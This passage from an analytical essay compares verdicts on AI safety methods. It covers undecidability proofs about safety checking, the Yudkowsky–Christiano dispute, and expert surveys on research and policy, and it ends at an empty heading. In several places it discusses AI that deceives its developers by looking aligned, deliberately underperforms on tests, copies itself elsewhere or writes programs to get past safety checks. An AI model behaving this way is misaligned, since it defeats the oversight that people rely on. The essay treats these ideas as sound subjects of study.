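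When a label is a probability, it also matters whether it applies to each method in a box or to the whole box. Suppose a box holds ten methods, each with a 1 percent chance of working. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or nearly 10 percent. If all ten depend on the same assumption and fail together, it stays close to 1 percent. "May be" could describe every method in the first box correctly and still understate the prospects of the box almost tenfold. "Promising" has the opposite problem, since one good idea might earn the label for a box in which the others were hopeless.

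### How much real disagreement is there?

The two ratings differ less than their labels suggest. Both class most short-term safeguards as limited aids, and "promising" does not mean "sufficient" in either. Turchin calls value learning "promising", for example, but it is a local solution, so by the later reasoning of Turchin and colleagues it would not be enough unless people could apply it globally.

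However, the agreement is weak evidence that the verdicts are correct, because Turchin had read the survey's arguments before he chose his labels. He began his map as an illustration of the survey, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thank him, along with dozens of other people, for comments on it.

Turchin may still disagree about research with Sotala and Yampolskiy, who consider all seven proposals worth further study. If his labels exclude one another, a "marginal" method does not deserve more research, and he rejected their recommendation on regulation, human enhancement, confinement and motivational weaknesses. But he may simply have chosen the label that described each method best, in which case he could call confinement "marginal" and still want someone to write the software.

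## What it means to call a method unworkable

Turchin never used his label "no", but other writers have ruled methods out. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that none of the pure bottom-up methods "seems workable", and Yampolskiy later argued that no method could keep a superintelligence both safe and fully under human control. Calling a method unworkable can mean that it is impossible in principle, that nobody could make it work in the time left, or that competition or refusal would defeat it.

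| Claim | Invented example | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible in principle | No AGI can have safe goals | An AGI with safe goals, or an error in the argument |
| Impossible in the time left | Value learning needs 30 more years, and AGI is 10 years away | Much faster research, or a delay of 20 years in AGI |
| Defeated by competition or refusal | Companies that confine their AGIs will lose their customers to companies that don't | Companies that confine their AGIs and keep their customers, or a rule that binds everyone |

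People often call a method impossible when they haven't proved that it is. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "impossible" can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms or can mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky admitted that he had always used it in the second way. He also pointed out that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. But the counterexample has to match the claim. One safe AGI would refute "no AGI can be safe", but not "no program can tell which AGIs are safe".

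Failed attempts are weak evidence of impossibility in principle. Yampolskiy quotes Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback. Christiano observes that clearly stated algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either solvable within ten years or provably impossible, so early failures reveal little about how hard a problem is unless they lead to a proof. He adds that proving alignment impossible would be useful, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI and people could more easily agree to stop.

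What would help also depends on why a method is called unworkable. If the problem with confinement is that rivals won't use it, better confinement software helps only if it makes confinement cheaper or more attractive. The rest of the problem is political. If the problem is lack of time, a pause in AGI development could make a method workable without any change to the method.

### The argument from undecidability

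The most rigorous claims of impossibility in principle come from computability theory, the mathematical study of what computer programs can and cannot work out. They concern one method in particular, which is to examine an AI's program and decide whether it is safe. The argument has three premises:

1. An AI is a computer program.
2. Safety is a property of what a program does, and some programs have it while others lack it.
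3. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a property of that kind.

It follows that no program can correctly decide, for every AI, whether it is safe.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) defends the first premise with an argument from physics. An AI is a physical machine, and as far as physicists know, no physical machine can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. (A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.) Greater intelligence might let an AI compute things faster, but the AI would still be subject to the limits that apply to all programs.

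The third premise is Rice's theorem (1953). It covers properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever produces a certain output, but not properties of its text, such as its length, which anyone can measure. The theorem rests on Alan Turing's earlier proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies Turing's result to AI. Suppose someone has written a checker that always correctly reports whether a given program would harm people.

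1. Take any program T that cannot affect the outside world, and ask whether it ever halts.
2. Write a new program that runs T and, if T finishes, goes on to do something harmful.
3. Give the new program to the checker. It is harmful exactly if T halts.
4. The checker's answer therefore settles whether T halts. Since this works for every T, the checker would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable, so it cannot exist.

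*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a smaller example. A program searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and takes a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. Someone who watched it run for a million steps would see nothing wrong but still would not know whether it was safe. Pérez-Acle shows that, for simple prohibitions, anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it break the rule, but no method can clear every safe program.

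Because real computers have limited memory, a perfect general check is possible in theory, but it would take far too much computation to be practical. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ states to check, and a single megabit already allows about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that the checking would need a much larger computer, and that checking that computer would need an even larger one.

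Fox disputes the second premise, arguing that safety may depend on how a program computes as well as on what it computes. If a driverless bus has one second to choose between hitting a cyclist and going over a cliff, a program that takes a minute to reach the right answer is no use, even though a faster program with the same answer would be. A program might also write a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it, and then erase it before giving a harmless output. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties like these, so Fox considers it an open question whether a general check for them exists.

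His objection defeats a proof but doesn't provide a way to check whether an AI is contained, and he still suspects that no program can decide this in general. Rice's theorem still applies to purely behavioural requirements, such as the requirement that a system never give a harmful answer.

### Systems that people can check

Rice's theorem rules out a check that works on every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability argument and propose that developers start with components proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment, rather than train a system and then try to find out whether it is aligned. Developers could build an unlimited number of systems this way, each with a proof that it is aligned.

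Such a system must also be certain to halt, because an output that never comes cannot be checked. A basic neural network meets this condition because it performs a fixed amount of computation on each input. In theory, someone could test all 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits, but even 300-bit inputs would require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ tests.

An easier option is to attach a filter, a "judge" program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The combined system's output then always passes the judge's check, whatever the model inside it does. Melo and colleagues compare this to the classifiers that developers use to block harmful answers from language models. However, those classifiers are themselves trained and come with no proof.

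The filter moves most of the difficulty into building the judge. Melo and colleagues assume someone has already written a program that correctly recognises acceptable outputs, which is much of what value learning was supposed to achieve. Their judge also examines one output at a time, but an AI agent runs a model in a loop and takes many actions, which might cause harm together even if each is harmless alone.

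A loop may also never end. One remedy is a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. Another is to give the agent the utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that keeps rising with time until it exceeds any possible reward. An agent with this function would eventually prefer to stop. But developers would first have to ensure that the trained agent really had this function and not some other goal, which is the problem the proposal was meant to help with. The counter is more dependable because it works whatever the agent wants, as long as the agent cannot tamper with it.

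Melo and colleagues say that halting makes a system's alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned, and that the check might still take too long to be practical.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already objected that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. Engineers can verify train-scheduling software because its inputs and tasks are limited, but a system that helps with epidemics or climate change needs the state of the world as its input. Yet they concede that an approximate check could achieve any error rate above zero, however small. A very small error rate would be excellent for most purposes.

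Self-modification makes the problem worse. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) accepts that it may be possible to check one fixed system that halts. But it proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is no longer general. Having a second AGI supervise the first does not help, because someone would then have to check the supervisor.

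The proof does not fully support this conclusion. A system that could rewrite everything except its output filter would keep changing its behaviour, yet every output would still satisfy the judge. Gumbau Mezquita would probably answer that protecting the filter makes the system less general, since he says that shields and boxes sacrifice generality, speed or certainty. That may be true, but a slightly less general AGI could still be extremely useful.

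The feasibility of a safety check also depends on whether it must approve every safe system. A check that may reject safe programs can avoid approving unsafe ones, if only by rejecting everything, but it is practical only if enough useful systems can pass. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical", meaning it comes mainly from programs built to cause trouble. This is encouraging for ordinary software, but less so for a capable AI that writes programs to get past the check.

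### From a theorem to a forecast

Yampolskiy agrees that developers who design a particular AI to be safe can escape Rice's theorem. He doubts that they will be the ones who build the first AGI. About 10,000 people attend NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and perhaps 100 of them attend a safety workshop there. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues, their share of the work is

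(100 × 10) / (100 × 10 + 9,900) ≈ 0.09

so Yampolskiy puts the chance that people will have to deal with an "arbitrary" AI at around 91 percent.

He is now predicting that other developers will build AGI first, not arguing that checkable AI is impossible in principle. Attendance at a workshop is poor evidence for that prediction. A team with little interest in safety research could still put a filter on its system, and a safety-minded team could train a large neural network that nobody knows how to verify, so the 91 percent figure could be too high or too low.

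Yampolskiy has another argument that does not depend on who builds the AI. Suppose an AI must follow every order exactly, and someone orders it to disobey. Whatever it does, it fails to follow the order exactly, so perfect control is impossible. The argument is correct, but a human employee could not carry out that order either, and that does not usually lead people to call employees unmanageable. Yampolskiy also argues that an AI left to decide what is best for people is no longer under their control, and that intermediate arrangements trade some safety for some control.

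These arguments count against achieving perfect safety together with perfect control. Yampolskiy thinks anything less is inadequate, because when everyone's existence is at risk "there is no such thing as partial safety". Yet a method that cut the chance of extinction from 50 percent to 1 percent would be an enormous improvement, and someone who accepted all of his arguments could still consider it a success.

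### Yudkowsky and the first critical try

Yudkowsky is at least as pessimistic as Yampolskiy, but his standard for an acceptable AGI is far lower. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, he says he would accept a powerful and useful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also denies that alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

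Yudkowsky compares the missing knowledge to ReLU, a simple function that made neural networks much easier to train. Researchers had used a more complicated and fragile function for decades before adopting it. Simple and reliable alignment methods may exist too, but he does not expect anyone to find them in time.

His argument begins with competition. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can build an AGI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leading developers all held back, they would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. Building a weak, safe system would not help either, because it could not prevent a rival from building a dangerous one months later.

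Somebody would therefore have to use a powerful AGI for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky's example, which he says he does not advocate, is burning all the GPUs, the chips that run most AI. An AGI able to do that could also kill everyone. Its developers would have to train it in conditions where mistakes were survivable, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to conditions where a mistake would be fatal. He calls this getting alignment right on the "first critical try".

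Experience with weaker systems would be of limited help, because some problems appear late. For example, a system might not learn to deceive its programmers by looking aligned until it was very capable. If that problem appears at about the average time, roughly half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear even later. Developers could try to provoke these problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to guess what the problems were and hope that their solutions still worked when the real problems appeared.

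Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he expected researchers to learn a great deal before then from experiments and non-fatal failures, as they do in other fields. He thought the main difficulty was institutional, because developers could press ahead without having solved the problem. He also rejected the idea of a pivotal act, arguing that aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually, for example by speeding up alignment research and demonstrating the risks.

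Yudkowsky and Christiano thus disagree largely about how far evidence from weaker systems applies to stronger ones. This is hard to settle by experiment. A safety method that fails when developers move to a more capable model supports Yudkowsky, but one that keeps working is only modest evidence for Christiano, because the new model may still be below the dangerous level. A long series of successes, with problems appearing early and solutions lasting through many generations of models, would count for more. If all the major developers successfully restrained themselves, that would weaken a separate part of Yudkowsky's case, the claim that competition sets a deadline.

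Yudkowsky has since put his hopes in restraint. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, quotes a January 2024 statement from MIRI that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They think people should first enhance human minds, for example by uploading them, and let the enhanced humans work on alignment. Carlsmith understands the plan to begin with a global pause. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an international halt. A pause would still be only a delay, as *AGI Ruin* warned, but it could provide time to enhance human minds.

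### Verdicts that depend on how hard the problem is

Carlsmith offers a way to describe such disagreements in the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He separates the "problem profile", which is how hard alignment really is and in what ways, from the "competence profile", which is how well civilisation responds. Nature sets the first. It includes such facts as which kinds of training lead AIs to scheme against their developers, and how much performance an AI loses if its reasoning has to stay readable to humans. People can improve the second. The overall chance of avoiding failure is

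P(no failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(no failure | profile)

where the sum runs over all the problem profiles that people might face. The right question about a method is how much it raises this total, so a method can be worthwhile even if it fails completely in the hardest cases.

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, method A helps only if the problem is of medium difficulty, while method B helps a little at medium difficulty and more if the problem is hard. The last two columns show how much each method raises the chance of avoiding failure.

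| Difficulty | Probability for an optimist | Probability for a pessimist | Gain from A | Gain from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |

For the optimist, A adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the chance of avoiding failure, and B adds 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.07, so A is better. For the pessimist, A adds only 0.06 and B adds 0.16. The pessimist might well call A unworkable and the optimist might call it promising, although they agree about what A would do at every level of difficulty. Evidence about how difficult the problem is might bring them closer, but arguing about A would not.

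Carlsmith thinks protecting against the worst case may not be the best use of extra resources. But he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that alignment is extremely hard, and objects that many approaches offer no plan if it is. The "target case" tags in the 2025 shallow review record how optimistic an agenda's assumptions are, which makes it easier to see whether a set of agendas leaves the hard cases uncovered.

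Whether a method is adequate also depends on what else people do. Carlsmith imagines that each developer has a range of AI capabilities it can handle safely. Safety research extends this range, risk evaluation shows where it ends, and restraint keeps the developer from going beyond it. Confinement might be adequate for a developer that recognised when its AGI was becoming too capable to confine and stopped there, but the same software would be inadequate for one that could not tell, or that kept going because a rival was close behind.

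Carlsmith acknowledges that a single scale from easy to hard is a simplification. Two problems could be equally hard overall, yet research into the inner workings of AI models might help greatly with one and hardly at all with the other. A useful verdict on a method therefore includes the condition it depends on. For example, the verdict might be that a written constitution is workable if values learned in training carry over to unfamiliar situations. This is more informative than "promising" or "unworkable", and researchers can see from it what to test.

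## Scores from panels of experts

Researchers can also build such conditions into the questions they put to experts. For example, they can ask whether $10 million would bring measurable progress in a line of research within two years, rather than whether the research is promising, and then publish the average answer. These scores are easier to examine than Turchin's labels because readers can usually see the question and the number of people who answered it. But the results can look contradictory. Two panels placed outside audits of AI models near the top, while a third placed mandatory audits near the bottom.

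### Importance times tractability

The most detailed ranking covers technical research but not policy or governance. O'Brien and colleagues divided this research into 105 areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 43 who described their background, 84 percent worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and 7 percent in public policy.

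Each respondent chose the categories they knew best. They then said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5):

- **Importance:** Solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
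- **Tractability:** An additional, targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress on those challenges.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers for each area and multiplied the two averages:

promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. They calculated scores for the 76 areas with at least three ratings on both questions. The table shows the 15 areas they list as most promising, with the number of raters in parentheses.

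| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
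| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring how groups of AI agents behave | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of groups of AI agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Estimating cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
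| 11 | Safety of interactions among AI agents | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
| 12 | How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| 13 | Checking and applying methods for looking inside models | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 14 | Better methods and measures for testing AI | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |
| 15 | Controls on models that developers do not trust | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |

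O'Brien and colleagues count nine of these 15 areas as work on evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. Theoretical work scored badly, and research on loss landscapes, which describe how a network's error changes as its internal settings change, came last at 4.67.

Some responses from the 2015 survey have rough counterparts here. Controls on untrusted models, which are meant to keep a system safe even if it tries to escape control, resemble confinement and came 15th. Formal verification came 54th. Value learning has no single counterpart, but managing conflicts between values came 10th, and better ways of finding out what people want came 43rd. Uploading, listed as "whole-brain emulation", received too few ratings for a score.

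The high scores for testing need interpretation, because a test makes people safer only if someone acts on the result. Experts rated importance on the assumption that people would put the solutions into practice, but the wording of the question left it unclear whether this includes holding back a model that does badly. Two experts with the same opinion of a test could therefore give it different scores.

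The score also does not account for harm. One respondent worried that research on forecasting new abilities, the top-scoring area, would help people build more capable AI, which would offset the research's safety benefits. Someone who shared this worry could still strongly agree with both statements.

O'Brien and colleagues list separately the areas that scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability.

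| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlling who and what can reach a model | 4.75 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Secure supply chains for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 | 1.57 |
| How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that define it | 4.50 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
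| Hardware that keeps computations secret and isolated | 4.57 | 3.43 | 1.14 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Using weaker AIs to help train stronger ones | 4.00 | 3.22 | 0.78 |

They recommend larger programmes for important areas of this kind, especially in security, with more than $10 million and two to five years each. This makes sense where the main obstacle is the amount of engineering required, as it probably is for secure supply chains. Money is less clearly the obstacle to getting a model to reveal what it knows. If nobody has a good idea of how to do that, $100 million might not achieve much more than $10 million. Both kinds of area would get a low score on the tractability question.

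### Problems with the arithmetic

The top area owes its place to very few people. Only three rated its importance, and all three gave it the maximum. If a fourth had chosen "neutral", its average importance would have been

(5 + 5 + 5 + 3) / 4 = 4.5

and its promise score 4.5 × 4.25, or about 19.1. That would have moved it from first place to a tie for fourth with tests of hacking ability. Eight of the top 15 areas have importance scores from only three or four people.

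Statisticians measure this kind of uncertainty with the standard error, which is roughly how far an average is likely to be from the one that a much larger group would give:

standard error = s / √n

The standard error of a panel's average score is s/√n, where s is the typical spread of opinion and n is the number of raters. If s is about one point, the standard error is 0.58 with three raters and 0.25 with 16. An error of 0.58 in the top area's importance score would change its promise score by about 2.5 points, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place.

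Small groups also tend to produce extreme averages, whether high or low. The top two areas on the list had only three raters for importance, and the bottom three had only three raters each, so the highest and lowest rankings are among the least certain.

Comparisons between categories are even weaker because different people rated different categories. The four areas in the category on how deep learning works ranked 68th, 74th, 75th and 76th. Each had three raters, probably the same three people. They may have been right about their field, or they may have been strict. More generous raters with the same knowledge could have moved the whole category up.

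Many respondents may also have rated their own work. O'Brien and colleagues first invited researchers who had lead-authored the papers used as examples of each area. This is a good way to find people who understand an area, but those people have often chosen it because they think it matters. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much this affected the scores. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders, but it could also reflect researchers' belief in their own fields.

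Even with many impartial raters, the scores would measure agreement with a statement rather than the size of an effect. Suppose one expert is certain that an area would cut the risk by 2 percent and considers that significant, while another thinks a different area would probably cut the risk by half. The first might choose "strongly agree" and the second "agree", which would give the smaller effect the higher score.

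Multiplication would make sense if the numbers were real quantities. A funder would like to know

reduction in risk from $10 million = reduction if the area were solved × share of the area that $10 million would solve

An area with a promise score of 20 is not necessarily twice as promising as one with a score of 10. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving area A would cut the risk by 20 percent, but $10 million would solve only a hundredth of it, for a reduction of 0.2 percent. Solving area B would cut the risk by 2 percent, but $10 million would solve half of it, for a reduction of 1 percent. B is therefore five times as good a use of the money. On the five-point scales, A might score 5 × 2 = 10 and B 4 × 5 = 20, so B would look only twice as good.

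The order itself depends on how the answers are numbered. Numbering them from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would subtract one point from every average. Better methods for testing AI would then score 3.14 × 3.20, or about 10.06, and move ahead of research on how language models reason, which would score 4.00 × 2.50 = 10. Some surveys number the same five answers from −2 to 2, which would have stranger effects. Controlling access to models would score

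1.75 × (−0.25) ≈ −0.44

while loss landscapes, in last place on the published list, would score

(−1) × (−0.67) ≈ 0.67

because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Nobody would sensibly rank research this way, but the experts' answers would be exactly the same. The averages can be useful for comparing areas on one question at a time, though small differences in their product mean very little.

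The list of the top 15 also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues say that it includes only areas with averages of at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but safety of interactions among AI agents has a tractability score of 3.86, and research on how language models reason has 3.50. Exactly 15 areas meet the rule, but two of them are missing from the list: transparency and communication protocols, which came 16th, and aligning AI with people whose values differ, which came 19th. O'Brien and colleagues seem to have listed the 15 areas with the highest promise scores instead.

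Research on language models' reasoning appeared among both the most promising areas and the important but hard ones. Its perfect score for importance, from three raters, raised its promise score despite its middling tractability. A funder with $10 million could see the first list as a reason to fund the research and the second as a reason for caution. The separate averages for importance and tractability are therefore more useful here than the promise score.

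Twenty-nine areas have no score, only because too few people answered. They include every area in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and AI systems other than language models, as well as tests of how well AI can automate AI research, which are directly relevant to the fear that AIs will improve themselves. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that were not among the 105.

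Some results are more dependable. Sixteen people rated research on finding hidden abilities, which includes catching models that deliberately do badly on tests, and they agreed closely on both questions. The nine who rated monitoring of AI agents agreed almost as closely. These ratings reasonably support the view that modest sums could improve testing and monitoring, even if the exact order of the areas is mostly noise.

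For other areas, the average hides disagreement among the raters. Twelve people rated the importance of research on AI systems designed so that people can verify their safety. The average was 3.92, which looks like mild agreement that the research is important. But the variance, a measure of how far the answers were from their average, was 2.63, the highest of any area, so some raters must have strongly agreed and others must have disagreed. Funding this research could be a good bet or a waste of money, depending on which raters are right, and a funder who saw only the average would not know they were divided.

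### What companies should do

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier survey on what AI companies should do to be safe. Of the 92 experts invited from companies, universities and civil society, 51 responded, a much higher proportion than in the survey of research areas. The respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The paper uses "AGI labs" to mean companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build AGI or do similar research.

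The experts agreed with nearly every proposal. The average score was 1.39, and only 4.5 percent of the ratings were disagreements. Outside audits of models scored 1.8, and 98 percent of respondents agreed that labs should commission them. Risk assessments before release and tests for dangerous capabilities scored 1.9.

| Practice | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Assess risks before releasing a model | 1.9 |
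| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Notify a government body before release | 0.9 |
| Notify people whom the system could affect | 0.9 |
| Let other labs scrutinise one's work | 0.7 |
| Avoid sudden jumps in capability | 0.6 |
| Notify other labs | 0.4 |

Respondents could agree with a statement without saying what a lab should give up to adopt the practice, or which practices it should drop if it could adopt only ten. The median respondent spent 11 minutes on the survey, which allows about 15 seconds per statement. The scores are good evidence that experts saw few of these practices as mistakes, but weak evidence about which ones would do the most good.

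Schuett and colleagues drew partly on the labs' own practices, so many of the statements also described things that labs already did or planned to do. This may help explain why lab employees agreed more strongly (1.54 on average) than people in civil society (1.36) or academics (1.16).

The lower scores are more informative. A lab that lets rivals scrutinise its work could lose a commercial advantage, and avoiding jumps in capability could slow it down. Avoiding jumps drew the most disagreement of any practice, at 16.2 percent, even though a slow and steady increase in capability would make a soft takeoff more likely. The experts were less united about this practice than about testing, though they did not reject it.

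The 2024 survey of 76 experts came closer to measuring what works, because its panel rated 27 measures for effectiveness and technical feasibility. Outside audits again ranked near the top. The survey covered systemic risks from general-purpose AI, such as damage to critical infrastructure and democratic processes and effects on jobs and the environment, so a high rating is only weak evidence that a measure could stop an AGI from taking control. The technical feasibility ratings also didn't cover whether companies or governments would adopt a measure.

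### What governments could do

Ojanen and colleagues addressed adoption directly by asking experts to rate desirability and probability separately. They invited 203 experts, of whom 22 answered in the first round and 19 in the second. Among respondents, 86 percent considered it desirable to have strong global governance of AI, through treaties or international bodies, by the end of the decade, and 28 percent considered it likely. Respondents were more divided on severe safety restrictions for larger models, which 48 percent considered desirable and 46 percent considered unlikely in the next few years.

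Four in five of the experts expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and 86 percent considered this undesirable. When asked what would keep European regulation up to date, 84 percent rated money and staff for enforcement as important, a higher share than for any other factor. A forecast that considered only whether a law would pass would leave out whether it could be enforced.

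Ojanen and colleagues also found that citizen participation, which most respondents considered desirable, came last when they had to rank their priorities for AI governance. Schuett and colleagues' survey didn't make respondents choose between practices, so some that scored high might have done equally badly in a ranking. But some members of the European panel found ranking hard because they considered many options equally important, so Ojanen and colleagues dropped ranking questions from their second round.

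In early 2025 the research organisation RAND carried out a similar study in the United States, with a stronger focus on catastrophe. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes how 24 experts on AI technology and policy judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. These measures might lead developers to reduce the chance of catastrophes such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.

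The experts had little enthusiasm for most of the measures and were unsure whether most were desirable or feasible. They became more doubtful about feasibility by the end. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

| Most promising | Least promising |
| --- | --- |
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Mandatory audits |
| Voluntary safety standards | Mandatory safety standards |
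| | Government restrictions on particular actors |

Romanosky and colleagues conclude that policymakers may do best to focus on measures that don't need the federal government. These include "safe harbors", which protect researchers from legal action when they look for flaws in AI systems, and well-designed programmes for disclosing risks.

The experts' doubt may have grown because they heard good arguments from one another, or because some followed the majority. Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025, around the time of the study, may also have made new federal rules look less likely.

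Some of the change may also have come from people leaving the panel. ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short summary of the RAND study, gives the number of experts as 16 instead of 24, which may be an error or the number who finished. In the European study, only 12 of the 22 people from the first round took part in the second. Suppose that half of a panel of 24 considered a measure feasible and eight of those 12 then left. Four of the remaining 16 would still consider it feasible, so support would fall from 50 to 25 percent without anyone changing their mind.

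The American and European panels seem to disagree sharply about voluntary measures, but they were asked different questions. Voluntary standards were one of the two most promising options in the RAND study, while 80 percent of the European respondents disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry regulating itself. One of them said that AI companies in Britain had promised early access to their models for testing and had not provided it. The European question was about what the EU should do. An American expert could agree that self-regulation is inadequate and still call it promising because they expect nothing stronger from the US government.

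### Why audits rank both high and low

The same kind of difference helps explain the results for audits. Each panel judged something different under a similar name.

| Study | What the experts judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schuett and colleagues | Whether labs should commission outside audits of their models | 98 percent agreed |
| The 2024 survey of 76 experts | Whether outside audits are effective and technically feasible | Near the top of 27 measures |
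| O'Brien and colleagues | Whether research on ways to audit AI is important and tractable | Too few ratings for a score |
| Romanosky and colleagues | Whether mandatory audits are a promising legal measure in the United States | Among the least promising of 11 kinds |

One person could give all of these answers without contradicting themselves. Suppose an expert thinks that audits of every leading developer would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percent, but that there is only a 5 percent chance of a law requiring them. Suppose they also think that voluntary standards would cut the risk by 4 percent and have a 50 percent chance of wide adoption. The expected reductions, using these invented numbers, are

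mandatory audits: 0.05 × 20 percent = 1 percent

voluntary standards: 0.5 × 4 percent = 2 percent

The expert would rate audits as much more effective and would want labs to commission them. If asked which legal measure was more promising, they would choose voluntary standards.

Schuett and colleagues' results fit this explanation to some extent. The same respondents who gave outside audits a score of 1.8 gave only 0.9 to notifying a government body before release, although they still mostly agreed with it. But they may simply have thought that notification would achieve less than an audit.

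Political feasibility is probably only part of the explanation. The experts in the RAND study were also unsure whether most of the measures were desirable, and voluntary audits may have advantages over compulsory ones. A company that wants to find its own mistakes has a reason to show auditors everything, while one that only wants to satisfy the law might show them as little as possible. A legal requirement might also fix auditing methods before anyone knew which ones worked. But voluntary audits leave out developers who refuse, and these may be the ones who most need an audit.

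The panels also differed in who took part and when. Schuett and colleagues surveyed their experts in April and May 2023, nearly two years before the RAND study, and their panel included employees of the labs. Some of the contrast could therefore reflect changes in opinion over time or differences in who was asked. A larger panel would not settle this unless its members were asked the same question. Saeri and colleagues, for example, asked 272 experts to rate risks instead of responses.

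It would be better to ask the same experts how much audits would reduce the risk if every leading developer had them, how much they would reduce it if only willing developers did, and how likely a law requiring them is. If the experts expected audits to be effective but doubted that a law would pass, campaigners would know that the obstacle was political. If they doubted that compulsory audits would find much, developing better auditing methods would be more useful than campaigning for a law.

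Until someone does this, the RAND study's low rating should matter more to a foundation choosing what to fund than to a member of Congress deciding whether to vote for mandatory audits, because the rating probably reflects a forecast of how Congress will vote.

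## How the 2015 verdicts compare with events up to 2026

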